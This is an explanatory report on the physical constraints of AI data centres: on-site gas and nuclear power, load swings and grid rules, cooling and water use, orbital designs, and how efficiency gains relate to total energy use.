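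A site that generates its own power needs spare capacity. Four 33 MW turbines are just enough to supply a 131 MW site. To keep running with one turbine under repair and another broken down, the owner needs six, or 50% more than the load requires. A grid customer shares spare power stations with millions of others.

Gas turbines expose neighbours to noise and to nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran turbines for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, over residents' objections.

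On-site generation may also reduce power problems for nearby electricity users. In *Certificates without Electrons?*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) compared areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. They estimate that the releases led to the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra power outage a year nearby, but found the opposite effect on power quality around data centres with their own generation. The evidence is indirect because companies rarely disclose where and when they train a model. The researchers relied mainly on release dates and could verify training details for only four models.

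Nuclear power is steady and produces no smog, but little new supply will be available soon. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner then planned to restart in 2028. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a target restart date of 2029. These two reactors and Palisades in Michigan have a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW, roughly what the computers at Fairwater alone will need.

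Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, are further off and will come too late for a developer who wants power within two years. Data centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from them grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The first unit under Google's 2024 agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power was planned for 2030.

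### Sudden swings in demand

An electricity grid has to produce as much power as its customers use at every moment. When demand drops suddenly, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises until power stations reduce their output. Grids normally cope because millions of customers switch things on and off at different times. Even when every air conditioner in a city is running during a heatwave, their compressors cycle at different moments. *From Barrier to Bridge* explains that AI training removes this protection because thousands of chips pause and resume together. Demand can then change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, while the automatic controls that adjust power stations work over minutes.

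Repeated swings in power demand can also wear out a generator's shaft if they match the frequency at which it naturally twists, because each swing then adds to the twisting.

Leaving the grid makes the swings harder to handle. A 50 MW drop is about 0.05% of average demand on the PJM grid, but 38% of the design load of the 131 MW site. The IEA says such swings can stretch the technical capabilities of on-site gas plants. Ghosh and colleagues therefore pair their turbines with batteries, which can respond in a fraction of a second. The combination kept the site stable in their simulations, but they did not demonstrate this at a working site of that size.

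Batteries for this job need to store little energy. Covering a 50 MW gap for ten seconds takes about 140 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two electric cars store, but delivering it that fast is difficult. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes putting a small battery and power electronics in each rack, so that the power drawn from the grid changes gradually when the chips pause. The system needs no changes to AI software, and its controller keeps the battery from running too low or overcharging.

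Operators can also smooth the load with software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a background program that makes the chips draw up to 800 watts when they would otherwise pause. The engineers rejected a version that would switch on only when needed, because it meant rewriting too much of the training software. On a large cluster, the program completely removed the power pulses caused by training. But it uses electricity for work that nobody needs, so a site with scarce power may prefer batteries.

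Grid operators have started to limit how fast a large customer's demand can change. According to Song and colleagues, Alberta's operator allows 10 MW a minute and Denmark's allows up to 60 MW. A 50 MW change in Alberta would therefore take at least five minutes.

Data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting from it. When the voltage dips, their protective equipment switches them to batteries and generators within moments. This protects each site, but if many switch at once, the grid suddenly has far too much power. In July 2024, a single fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 GW of data centres to disconnect. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that 3.8 GW disconnected on 22 July 2026, the largest such event in PJM's history. Sensors detected the disturbance from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power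 roiled largest US electric grid*).

The remedy is a "ride-through" rule, which requires a site to stay connected through brief dips in voltage. Texas regulators approved one that same month (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*), and PJM proposed its own in November.

### Earlier service in exchange for cuts

Connection studies test the hours of the year when the grid is under the most strain, but in most other hours the grid has spare capacity. A flexible connection uses that capacity to give the customer power earlier, and in return the customer agrees to cut its demand when the grid is under strain.

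One analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25%, equal to about 22 hours at full power. For the site with 100,000 chips, 22 idle hours would cost about $5 million in lost rent, compared with $2.1 billion for a year's wait. Cuts ten times as long would cost about $50 million, still far less than the wait.

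The estimate covers generating capacity but not every local line, so a site behind an overloaded substation would still have to wait. Cuts also tend to fall on the hottest afternoons, when people are still using AI services. A site can pause training, but to keep inference running it needs batteries, backup generators or spare capacity in another region.

Trials are encouraging but small. Ghosh and colleagues cite one in Phoenix that cut a computing cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while keeping its service commitments. It involved 256 GPUs, less than 1% of the number in the 100,000-chip example. The trial shows that software can choose which jobs to slow down, but not that a gigawatt campus running one huge training job could make a similar cut on request.

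### American rules in 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers, and data centres involve both. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It defined a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at high voltage, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The aim is to handle connection requests within 90 days, but customers may have to bring their own power or accept cuts to their supply, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*.

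PJM had already been working on a stricter plan, under which large new customers that did not arrange matching new power supplies would have been the first to have their power cut. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, but did not reject a registry of large customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that non-critical data centres should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, but said state regulators had to set that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

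PJM's new proposal, filed on 16 November, relies on customers who volunteer. It would study new power plants and large loads together in a single 12-month process, half the time it takes now, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Customers could choose a temporary service while the grid operator finishes upgrades, a guaranteed supply up to a fixed limit, or an interruptible one. Customers must be able to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A first failure brings a 120-day suspension, and a second ends the service. At $2.40 per chip-hour, a 120-day suspension would cost the example site nearly $700 million, so few owners would ignore an instruction.

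The proposal would also limit how much on-site generation can be subtracted when PJM calculates a customer's use of the grid. The limit would be 50 MW, with some exemptions. A data centre that wants the grid mainly as backup would therefore pay for more of it.

PJM wants the new services to start in March 2027, but expects to accept the first applications for the faster studies only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Those studies would finish around the end of 2028. A solar plant begun in December 2026 would be running by then, on the timetable that Newkirk and colleagues assume.

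Other regions offer different terms. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central plains, offers up to seven years of interruptible service as a temporary arrangement. It also proposes a service that would cut off customers' power entirely whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That might suit a bitcoin miner, but it would hardly suit an AI company that earns about $2.40 for each kilowatt-hour its chips use. New England would require new large customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies.

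Most of Texas has its own grid, which FERC's orders do not cover. A 2025 state law requires new sites of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. In June 2026, with 438 GW in the queue, Texas regulators approved a plan to study large projects together, starting with Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). To enter, most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July. That is about $6.6 million for the 131 MW site, little more than a day's rent on its chips, but a speculator with a gigawatt of requests would need $50 million.

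In early August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and threatened to deny access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances and water use (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The grid operator then said it would miss its first deadline for Batch Zero. *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026), a note by lawyers, advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting without the state's connection process. In September regulators softened their other connection rules, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The change makes it cheaper for both serious developers and speculators to keep their places in the queue.

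## Heat removal: cooling, water and climate

Almost all the power that reaches a site's chips turns into heat. Chips store next to no energy and send out only a trace as signals, so servers drawing 106 MW give off about 106 MW of heat for as long as they run. Pumps, fans and refrigeration machines carry that heat outdoors, and their electricity is a large part of the overhead that PUE measures.

### From the chip to the outside air

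The amount of coolant a rack needs follows from one formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Heat is in kilowatts and mass flow is in kilograms per second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of coolant by 1°C. The table applies the formula to a 130 kW rack, slightly less dense than Fairwater's racks, with coolant that warms by 10°C as it passes through.

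| | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Specific heat (kJ per kg per °C) | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Mass flow | 130 ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kg/s | 130 ÷ (1.0 × 10) = 13 kg/s |
| Volume | about 3 litres a second | about 11 cubic metres a second |

Three litres of water a second fits through a pipe five centimetres wide. Eleven cubic metres of air a second through the front of a rack would be a wind of about 20 miles an hour, and it would move faster through the servers, which leave much less open area. Letting the air warm by 20°C would halve the flow needed but expose the parts at the back of each server to hotter air. Stronger fans are a poor remedy because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so pushing twice the air through the same rack takes about eight times the electricity.

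Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, follows the heat through three cooling loops. In a liquid-cooled rack, each chip sits against a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside. Treated water, often mixed with antifreeze, carries heat from the plate out of the rack to a heat exchanger, where it warms a second loop of water without mixing with it. The second loop usually runs to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat from a cold side to a hot side. A third loop takes the heat from the hot side to outdoor equipment, most often a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water, or a dry cooler, which blows air over sealed pipes like a car radiator.

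Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so each transfer requires a temperature difference of a few degrees. Masanet uses 5°C as a rule of thumb for a dry cooler. If a rack accepts coolant at 45°C, outside air of up to 40°C can cool it without a chiller, reducing the three loops to two.

Heat removal from the chip's surface is far from its physical limit. An H100 gives off its 700 watts over about eight square centimetres, or less than 90 watts per square centimetre, though some spots run much hotter than the average. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites a laboratory design that removes up to 3,000 watts per square centimetre with water in microscopic channels, using 0.9 watts of pumping power.

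### Denser racks and older halls

The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA, which expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. At its peak, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power as 65 households.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks are some way below that, with cooling sized at 227 kW each in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The fourfold rise matches Kyber, a later Nvidia rack. Data Center Dynamics reported that Jensen Huang announced it in 2025 at 600 kW, planned for the second half of 2027. But James wrote in July 2026, in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, that Kyber had slipped by a year and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design. The analysts he cites blame a circuit board that connects the rack's parts, not the cooling. The IEA published its projection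 before that news, so the fourfold rise will probably come later than 2027.

Older halls cannot take such racks without modification. According to Zhang and colleagues, 130 kW is nearly 19 times the 2021 level, which implies about 7 kW per rack then. A single H100 server exceeds that, at 8.5 kW. For example, a hall with 1,000 rack positions at 7 kW each would have 7 MW of power and cooling, enough in total for fifty racks of 140 kW, but its fans spread cool air evenly over all 1,000 positions and cannot concentrate it on fifty.

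To convert the hall, the owner has to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, strengthen the power supply to each rack position and check the floor, because a new rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. The work has to go around any customers' servers running in the same room. As a partial measure, some owners fit a water-cooled door to the back of each rack, which cools the air as it leaves. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that many operators were struggling to reach the density that Nvidia's racks required.

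With Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, operators can no longer avoid liquid cooling by spreading the chips out. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, lists liquid cooling as a requirement even for a standalone eight-chip Rubin server of about 24 kW. The owner of an air-cooled hall can keep using older chips there but has to install liquid cooling before buying Rubin chips.

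New buildings avoid the conversion. Nvidia plans to ship containers with the racks, cables and cooling pipes already in place from early 2027, and says this will cut installation from six months to 14 days, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'*. The 14-day figure applies only if the site's power and outdoor cooling are ready, and those take far longer to prepare.

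### How climate sets the overhead

Two temperatures describe how well outdoor air can absorb heat. Dry-bulb temperature is what an ordinary thermometer shows. Wet-bulb temperature is what the thermometer shows with a wet cloth around its bulb and air moving past it, and it is the lowest temperature that can be reached by evaporating water into that air. The wet-bulb temperature is about 23°C on a desert afternoon at 40°C and 20% humidity, and about 30°C on a tropical afternoon at 33°C and 80% humidity.

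A dry cooler depends on the dry-bulb temperature and a cooling tower on the wet-bulb temperature. The tower therefore produces colder water in the desert than in the tropics, although the desert is hotter. When the outdoor equipment can cool the racks without a chiller, engineers call it free cooling. (The fans and pumps still use electricity.)

Warmer coolant makes free cooling possible in more hours of the year. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. Coolant entering the rack at 33°C with cooling towers, or 49°C with dry coolers, was enough to avoid chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every city except Abu Dhabi, which needed one degree more in each case. Nvidia's Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45°C, according to the company's Josh Parker in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), and at that temperature dry coolers would be enough on 77%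 of the world's land.

The remaining 0.5% of the year is the hottest 44 hours. An owner who wants to run at full speed through them needs a chiller and the power to drive it. Because engineers size a site's supply for its worst hours, even a chiller that runs so rarely can require a larger grid connection. The alternative is to slow the chips during those hours.

Newkirk and colleagues took their PUE range of 1.05 to 1.4 from a model by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet that picks the best cooling system for each location. For liquid cooling alone, Zhang and colleagues calculate a range of 1.07 to 1.19, assuming very efficient electrical equipment. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the measured PUE of each large campus. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports its measured PUE by country, for example in its *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* and *Indonesia Sustainability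 Fact Sheet* (both 2026).

| Site | Climate | Average PUE over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hamina, Finland (Google) | cold | 1.10 |
| Stockholm, Sweden (AWS) | cold | 1.09 |
| Henderson, Nevada (Google) | hot and dry | 1.09 |
| United Arab Emirates (AWS) | hot desert | 1.25 |
| Singapore (Google, two sites) | hot and humid | 1.12 and 1.14 |
| Jakarta, Indonesia (AWS) | hot and humid | 1.29 |

Climate explains only part of the differences in the table. Singapore and Jakarta have nearly the same weather, yet AWS's overhead in Jakarta is more than twice Google's in Singapore. Scale may be one reason. AWS withdrew 406 million litres of water in Indonesia in 2025 at 2.85 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, which implies an average IT load of only about 16 MW. AWS's PUE fell from 1.40 to 1.29 in one year in Jakarta and from 1.36 to 1.25 in two years in the Emirates. The weather didn't change that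 much in either place, so most of the improvement must have come from the equipment and how AWS runs it.

Most of the sites in the table also serve ordinary cloud customers, and many were built for air cooling. Zhang and colleagues estimate that liquid cooling uses 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulates a site in hot, humid Tampa, Florida, and finds that warm-water cooling has a higher PUE than chilled water in only 785 hours of the year, all when the servers are at a quarter of their load and the weather is cool and dry. The gap never exceeds 0.023, which is too small to affect the choice of system.

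A data centre can also have a low PUE and still waste electricity. Warm coolant makes chips leak more current, so the servers draw more power for the same work. This improves PUE, because server power is its denominator. Zhang and colleagues used measurements of current GPUs to find the coolant temperature that minimises the combined power of servers and cooling. With cooling towers, that temperature is 31°C in Hong Kong but only 21°C in San Francisco, where the air is cool enough that warmer coolant saves little. Running Rubin racks at 45°C may therefore save water and reduce the need for chillers but use somewhat more electricity. Nvidia's new cold plates may reduce the effect, but Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the chips' power stays constant at that temperature.

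### Water on site and at the power station

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a cooling tower that removed heat only by evaporation would use about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. Real towers use less when cool air takes some of the heat directly, and more when a chiller's compressor adds heat or when operators drain water to remove the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

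Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Masanet points out that analysts count "use" either as all the water that enters the site or as only the part that does not return to the sewer or river. AWS counts the water it withdraws.

For liquid cooling with towers, Zhang and colleagues calculate a WUE between 0.38 and 2.63, with a median of 1.2. At the median, the example site with 100,000 H100 chips would use about 960 million litres a year. That is 2.6 million litres a day, about as much as 5,000 American homes use indoors.

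Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but a site with a closed loop may still evaporate water outdoors to cool it. Liquid coolant always runs through the racks in a closed loop. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled water loop of a 100 MW data centre takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres once, which is less than the example site evaporates in a day.

Engineers have traditionally had to choose between saving water and saving electricity. Dry coolers use almost no water, but with cool racks they need chillers, which draw more power. The two largest fleets with published figures differ in this way. Google's average PUE is 1.09, against 1.14 for AWS, but Google used 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against Amazon's 0.12, as TechRadar reported. Amazon cools with outside air about 90% of the time and uses water only when it needs to. The comparison is rough because the companies'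 sites are in different climates and they may not count water alike.

At the example site, a difference of 0.05 in PUE is about 40 gigawatt-hours a year, worth $4 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the matching difference in water is about 820 million litres. A company that earns $2.1 billion a year from its chips can easily afford the extra electricity needed to save that water. But the extra electricity takes about 5 MW of the site's supply, enough for some 4,000 chips, so a shortage of power gives developers a reason to use more water.

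Warm coolant weakens the trade-off. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, dry coolers had a lower PUE than cooling towers in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, because the towers' spray pumps ran continuously while the dry coolers' fans could slow down. Nvidia says its dry-cooled design would save 54 million litres a day at a 2 GW site. That is 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the median that Zhang and colleagues calculate for towers, so the claim is credible for a site that would otherwise have used towers. The saving could shrink if the site needs extra cooling in extreme heat.

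Operators can also spray water only on hot days. If they start at 20°C instead of just above freezing, median water use falls from 1.2 to 0.37 litres per kilowatt-hour, and if they start at 30°C it falls to 0.03. They then use the water on the hottest days, when households and farms also need the most. Annual averages don't show this peak, and Masanet finds that studies have rarely considered it.

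Data centres use little water compared with farming, but they can take a large share of a small supply. Google's sites in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's water use. In Iowa, a group of data centres used 6% of its district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Google's total water use reached a record in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The company's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says its conservation projects put back about 78% of the fresh water it consumed. These projects help a town only if they are on the same river or aquifer.

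Song and colleagues report that the city council in Detroit, Michigan, passed a resolution in 2026 against unrestricted water use by data centres, and that a nearby utility authority suspended water to one data centre for 12 months. Such a suspension would have the same effect as a moratorium for a site that relied on cooling towers. A dry-cooled site needs water mainly for the initial fill of its cooling system, for its staff and for some humidifiers, so it could probably operate for the year on water delivered by truck. Sites can also cool with reclaimed wastewater, as AWS (2026) does at all its data centres in Singapore.

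Power stations also use water, which public arguments often mix with the water data centres use on site. According to Masanet, power stations consume between zero and nearly 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the fuel and the cooling, and some withdraw more than 200 litres but return most of it to the river. Hydropower causes the most confusion. If analysts attribute all the evaporation from reservoirs to electricity generation, American hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. If they subtract what would have evaporated anyway and divide the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses, the figure is 4.3. Choices like these can make estimates of American data centres' water use differ by a factor of 24.

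The choice of cooling shifts water use between the data center and the power station. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) models this for a hypothetical site in Oakland County, Michigan. Suppose dry cooling saves 1.2 litres on site but needs an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing. If power stations consume 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, they use 0.2 litres more and the total falls by 1 litre. With the 84-litre figure for hydropower, the same change seems to raise the total by about 7 litres. Dry cooling usually saves water overall, so it is worth checking the hydropower figure in any study that finds the reverse.

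### When cooling is a hard limit

At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft listed a cool climate and plentiful water among the needs of large training sites. Peter de Bock of the US Department of Energy called cooling a solvable problem and expected solutions to make warmer places usable, which often have more wind and solar power. Evidence since then supports de Bock's view for new buildings. Coolant at 45°C can shed its heat to hot desert air for most of the year, and Google runs data centres in Singapore with an energy overhead of 12 to 14%.

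Climate still matters where the grid connection has a fixed size. The example site's 131 MW would support about 109,000 H100 chips if its PUE in the hottest hours were 1.08, and about 84,000 if it were 1.4, a difference of about 25,000 chips. Cooling therefore affects how many chips the available power can run, but it would be the binding constraint only for a developer with power to spare.

Cooling is a hard limit in an existing air-cooled hall, which cannot take a 140 kW rack however much fan power is added. Converting the hall to liquid cooling removes the limit but takes time and money, and the owner may decide that a new building is quicker. Cooling can also be a hard limit where a site depends on evaporation and the local utility refuses to supply the water. Developers can avoid this by choosing dry coolers before they build, but switching later takes time and power they may not have.

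### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no wait for a grid connection. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists the main proposals. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch one million satellites and speaks of adding 100 GW of AI computing a year. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites. Google's Project Suncatcher may launch as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace has similar plans.

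Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

power = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 60°C, or 333 K, each square metre of surface radiates about 630 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so it emits about 1,260 watts per square metre of panel. Radiating a gigawatt of heat therefore takes a panel of about 0.8 square kilometres, or some 110 football pitches.

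That is large, but solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight would need about 2.4 square kilometres to generate a gigawatt, three times the area of the radiator.

Hotter radiators can be smaller because the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of their absolute temperature. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that going from 350 to 385 K (77 to 112°C) cuts the area by a factor of 1.46. The chips have to be hotter than the radiator, so their temperature limits restrict how hot it can be. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Elon Musk's remark that GPUs can work at 370 K to calculate that a 40 kW satellite would need 19 square metres of two-sided radiator. The paper considers it plausible to extend this to 100 kW without pumps, but the calculation leaves out emissivity, the heat a radiator absorbs and the difficulty of moving heat from the chips to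 the panel.

A more detailed design needs nearly four times the ideal radiator area at 60°C. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes units that each shed about 2 kW through a 2-by-3-metre radiator weighing about 5 kg, with electronics at about 80°C. A gigawatt would take 500,000 such units, with 3 square kilometres of radiator weighing 2,500 tonnes. To save mass, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes mounting the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel, so the satellite needs no separate radiator or pumps.

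Other objections concern reliability. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls heat the hidden bottleneck. In many orbits, a satellite's parts heat and cool repeatedly as it passes in and out of the Earth's shadow. Antennas and solar panels can block a radiator's view of empty space, and software would have to slow the chips before they overheated. A liquid-filled radiator also has to survive punctures. Cosmic radiation interrupts chips and forces them to restart, which matters less for short answers to users than for a training run across thousands of chips.

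Cooling in orbit remains possible. A developer there would not need a utility's water or have to wait for a grid connection, but would have to launch thousands of tonnes of equipment that technicians could not easily reach. On the ground, a dry cooler removes heat with a fan that a technician can replace in an afternoon.

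## Energy efficiency: what it changes and what it does not

Energy efficiency is the useful work a machine does with each unit of energy. In discussions of AI, the term covers three different ratios, which people often confuse with total energy use.

| Measure | Meaning | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt | a chip's arithmetic per second, divided by its power | up 30 to 40% a year for leading chips |
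| PUE | a building's power, divided by that of its computers | 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large sites, 1.5 to 1.7 at older ones |
| Energy per task | electricity for one answer, image or other job | down at least tenfold a year |
| Total energy use | all the electricity, in terawatt-hours | up 17% in 2025 for the world's data centres |

These figures come from the IEA's work of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. One formula connects the four measures:

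total energy = tasks × (operations per task ÷ operations per joule) × PUE

An operation is one addition or multiplication. A joule is one watt for one second, so operations per joule is the same as performance per watt. The part in brackets is the energy per task, before cooling and electrical losses.

One measure of energy use can improve while another gets worse. Suppose an owner replaces servers that draw 10 MW with new ones that do the same work on 5 MW. The draw of the cooling and power equipment falls only from 2 MW to 1.5 MW, because some of its losses do not depend on the load. The site's total falls from 12 MW to 6.5 MW, but its PUE (total power divided by server power) worsens from 1.2 to 1.3. Energy per task can also rise on a more efficient chip. If a new model does five times as much arithmetic per answer, a chip with 35% better performance per watt still uses 3.7 times as much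 energy per answer as before.

### Energy per query

Energy per task falls much faster than chips improve, mainly because of software. Researchers have roughly halved the arithmetic needed for a given level of model ability every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year, which brings the combined gain to about 3.8. For energy per task to fall tenfold in a year, the rest has to come from how companies run their models. They process many users' requests together (batching), store weights in fewer bits, and send easy questions to small models. Google reported that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025.

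Published figures for the energy used by one text answer still differ widely. The table combines company disclosures with figures from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, and *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a test on consumer hardware.

| Model and method | Watt-hours per query |
|---|---|
| Gemini, median text prompt, disclosed by Google in 2025 | 0.24 |
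| ChatGPT, average query, disclosed by OpenAI in 2025 | 0.34 |
| Models with over 200 billion weights in commercial service, estimate | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, public benchmark | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, IEA estimate | 2.25 |
| Model with 0.5 billion weights, consumer hardware, 2026 | 0.03 |
| Model with 4 billion weights and reasoning, consumer hardware, 2026 | 1.0 |

Much of the gap between the commercial figures and the benchmark comes from differences in method. The Microsoft researchers calculate that estimates that leave out batching and similar techniques overstate energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models under equal conditions but poor for estimating how much energy a large service uses.

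The company figures have a different weakness. OpenAI did not state the length of its average query, the hardware used or the mix of models. Google gave a median, which does not reflect how much energy the largest requests use. If 99 users each send a 0.24 watt-hour prompt and the hundredth starts a job that takes 50 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 watt-hours, the average is 0.74, and the single job uses about two thirds of the energy.

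Some AI tasks use much more energy than a plain text answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent calls a model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Counting only the GPUs, the IEA estimates that a plain answer from a large model uses about 0.3 watt-hours, an answer with reasoning from a medium-sized model uses about 7.6, and an agent that reasons uses about 50. Generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating a short text.

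The consumer hardware test shows that reasoning alone does not explain such differences. The 4-billion-weight model used 36 times as much energy as the smallest model, which the paper attributes to reasoning. But it wrote only about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models produce). Each token also took more than nine times as much energy because the model was larger.

### Why total use still rises

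Ordinary chat uses little of the electricity that data centres consume. Ten billion queries a day at 1 watt-hour each, a high estimate, would use about 3.7 TWh a year, less than 1% of the total. According to the IEA slides *Key questions on energy and AI*, the electricity data centres currently use could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA. If energy per task fell tenfold, those sites would have done about 15 times as much work as in 2024, measured in 2024 tasks. Model providers reported three times as many active users, so the average user would account for about five times as much work. The estimate is rough because some of the electricity went to training and some of the tenfold gain applies only to simple tasks. But it is consistent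 with a shift towards reasoning, agents and video, where one job can require as much work as a hundred older tasks.

The IEA infers future growth in these uses from the scale of investment and its own projections of electricity use. The companies that publish energy per query have not said how they will divide new capacity between training, agents and other uses. If agents spread more slowly than investors expect, some of the planned sites will be underused.

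Computing power for training has also grown faster than energy efficiency. Each year up to 2025, the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast but only 1.34 times as efficient, so their power needs roughly doubled. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### The rebound argument

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Economists call extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound, and they call it backfire if the extra use is large enough to raise total energy consumption. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

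1. Better chips and software lower the cost of AI work.
2. Sellers pass the saving on as lower prices.
3. Customers use more because it is cheaper.
4. Use grows by a larger factor than energy per task falls, so total energy rises.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of AI output has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Whether total energy use rises as a result depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If price and energy per task fall by the same proportion, total energy use rises only if the elasticity is above one.

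Estimates fall both above and below one. An earlier version of the same paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), put the short-run figure just above one and concluded that there was "limited scope" for Jevons's effect. Lisk (2026) studied purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and found 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the whole market. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) found no estimate for AI computation itself, but cited 1.2 for early cloud computing and about 0.5 from a later study. The table shows what each estimate would mean if prices and energy per task both halved.

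| Elasticity | Use | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | down 29% |
| 0.78 | 1.7 times as much | down 14% |
| 1.10 | 2.1 times as much | up 7% |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | up 15% |

With an elasticity of 1.10, even a thousandfold fall in price would only double total energy use. Some of the measured response also comes from customers switching from rival models, which moves energy use between companies without adding to it. Short-run price responses therefore cannot explain growth of 50% a year.

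The effect of an efficiency gain also depends on whether it cuts the cost of chips or only of electricity. At the earlier example site with 100,000 chips, electricity costs about $90 million a year and the chips would rent for $2.1 billion, so electricity is about 4% of the price. A chip that halved electricity use but cost the same and ran no faster would lower the price of computing by only 2%, and backfire would then need an elasticity of more than 20. Software that halves the chip time per answer halves the cost of the chips as well as the electricity.

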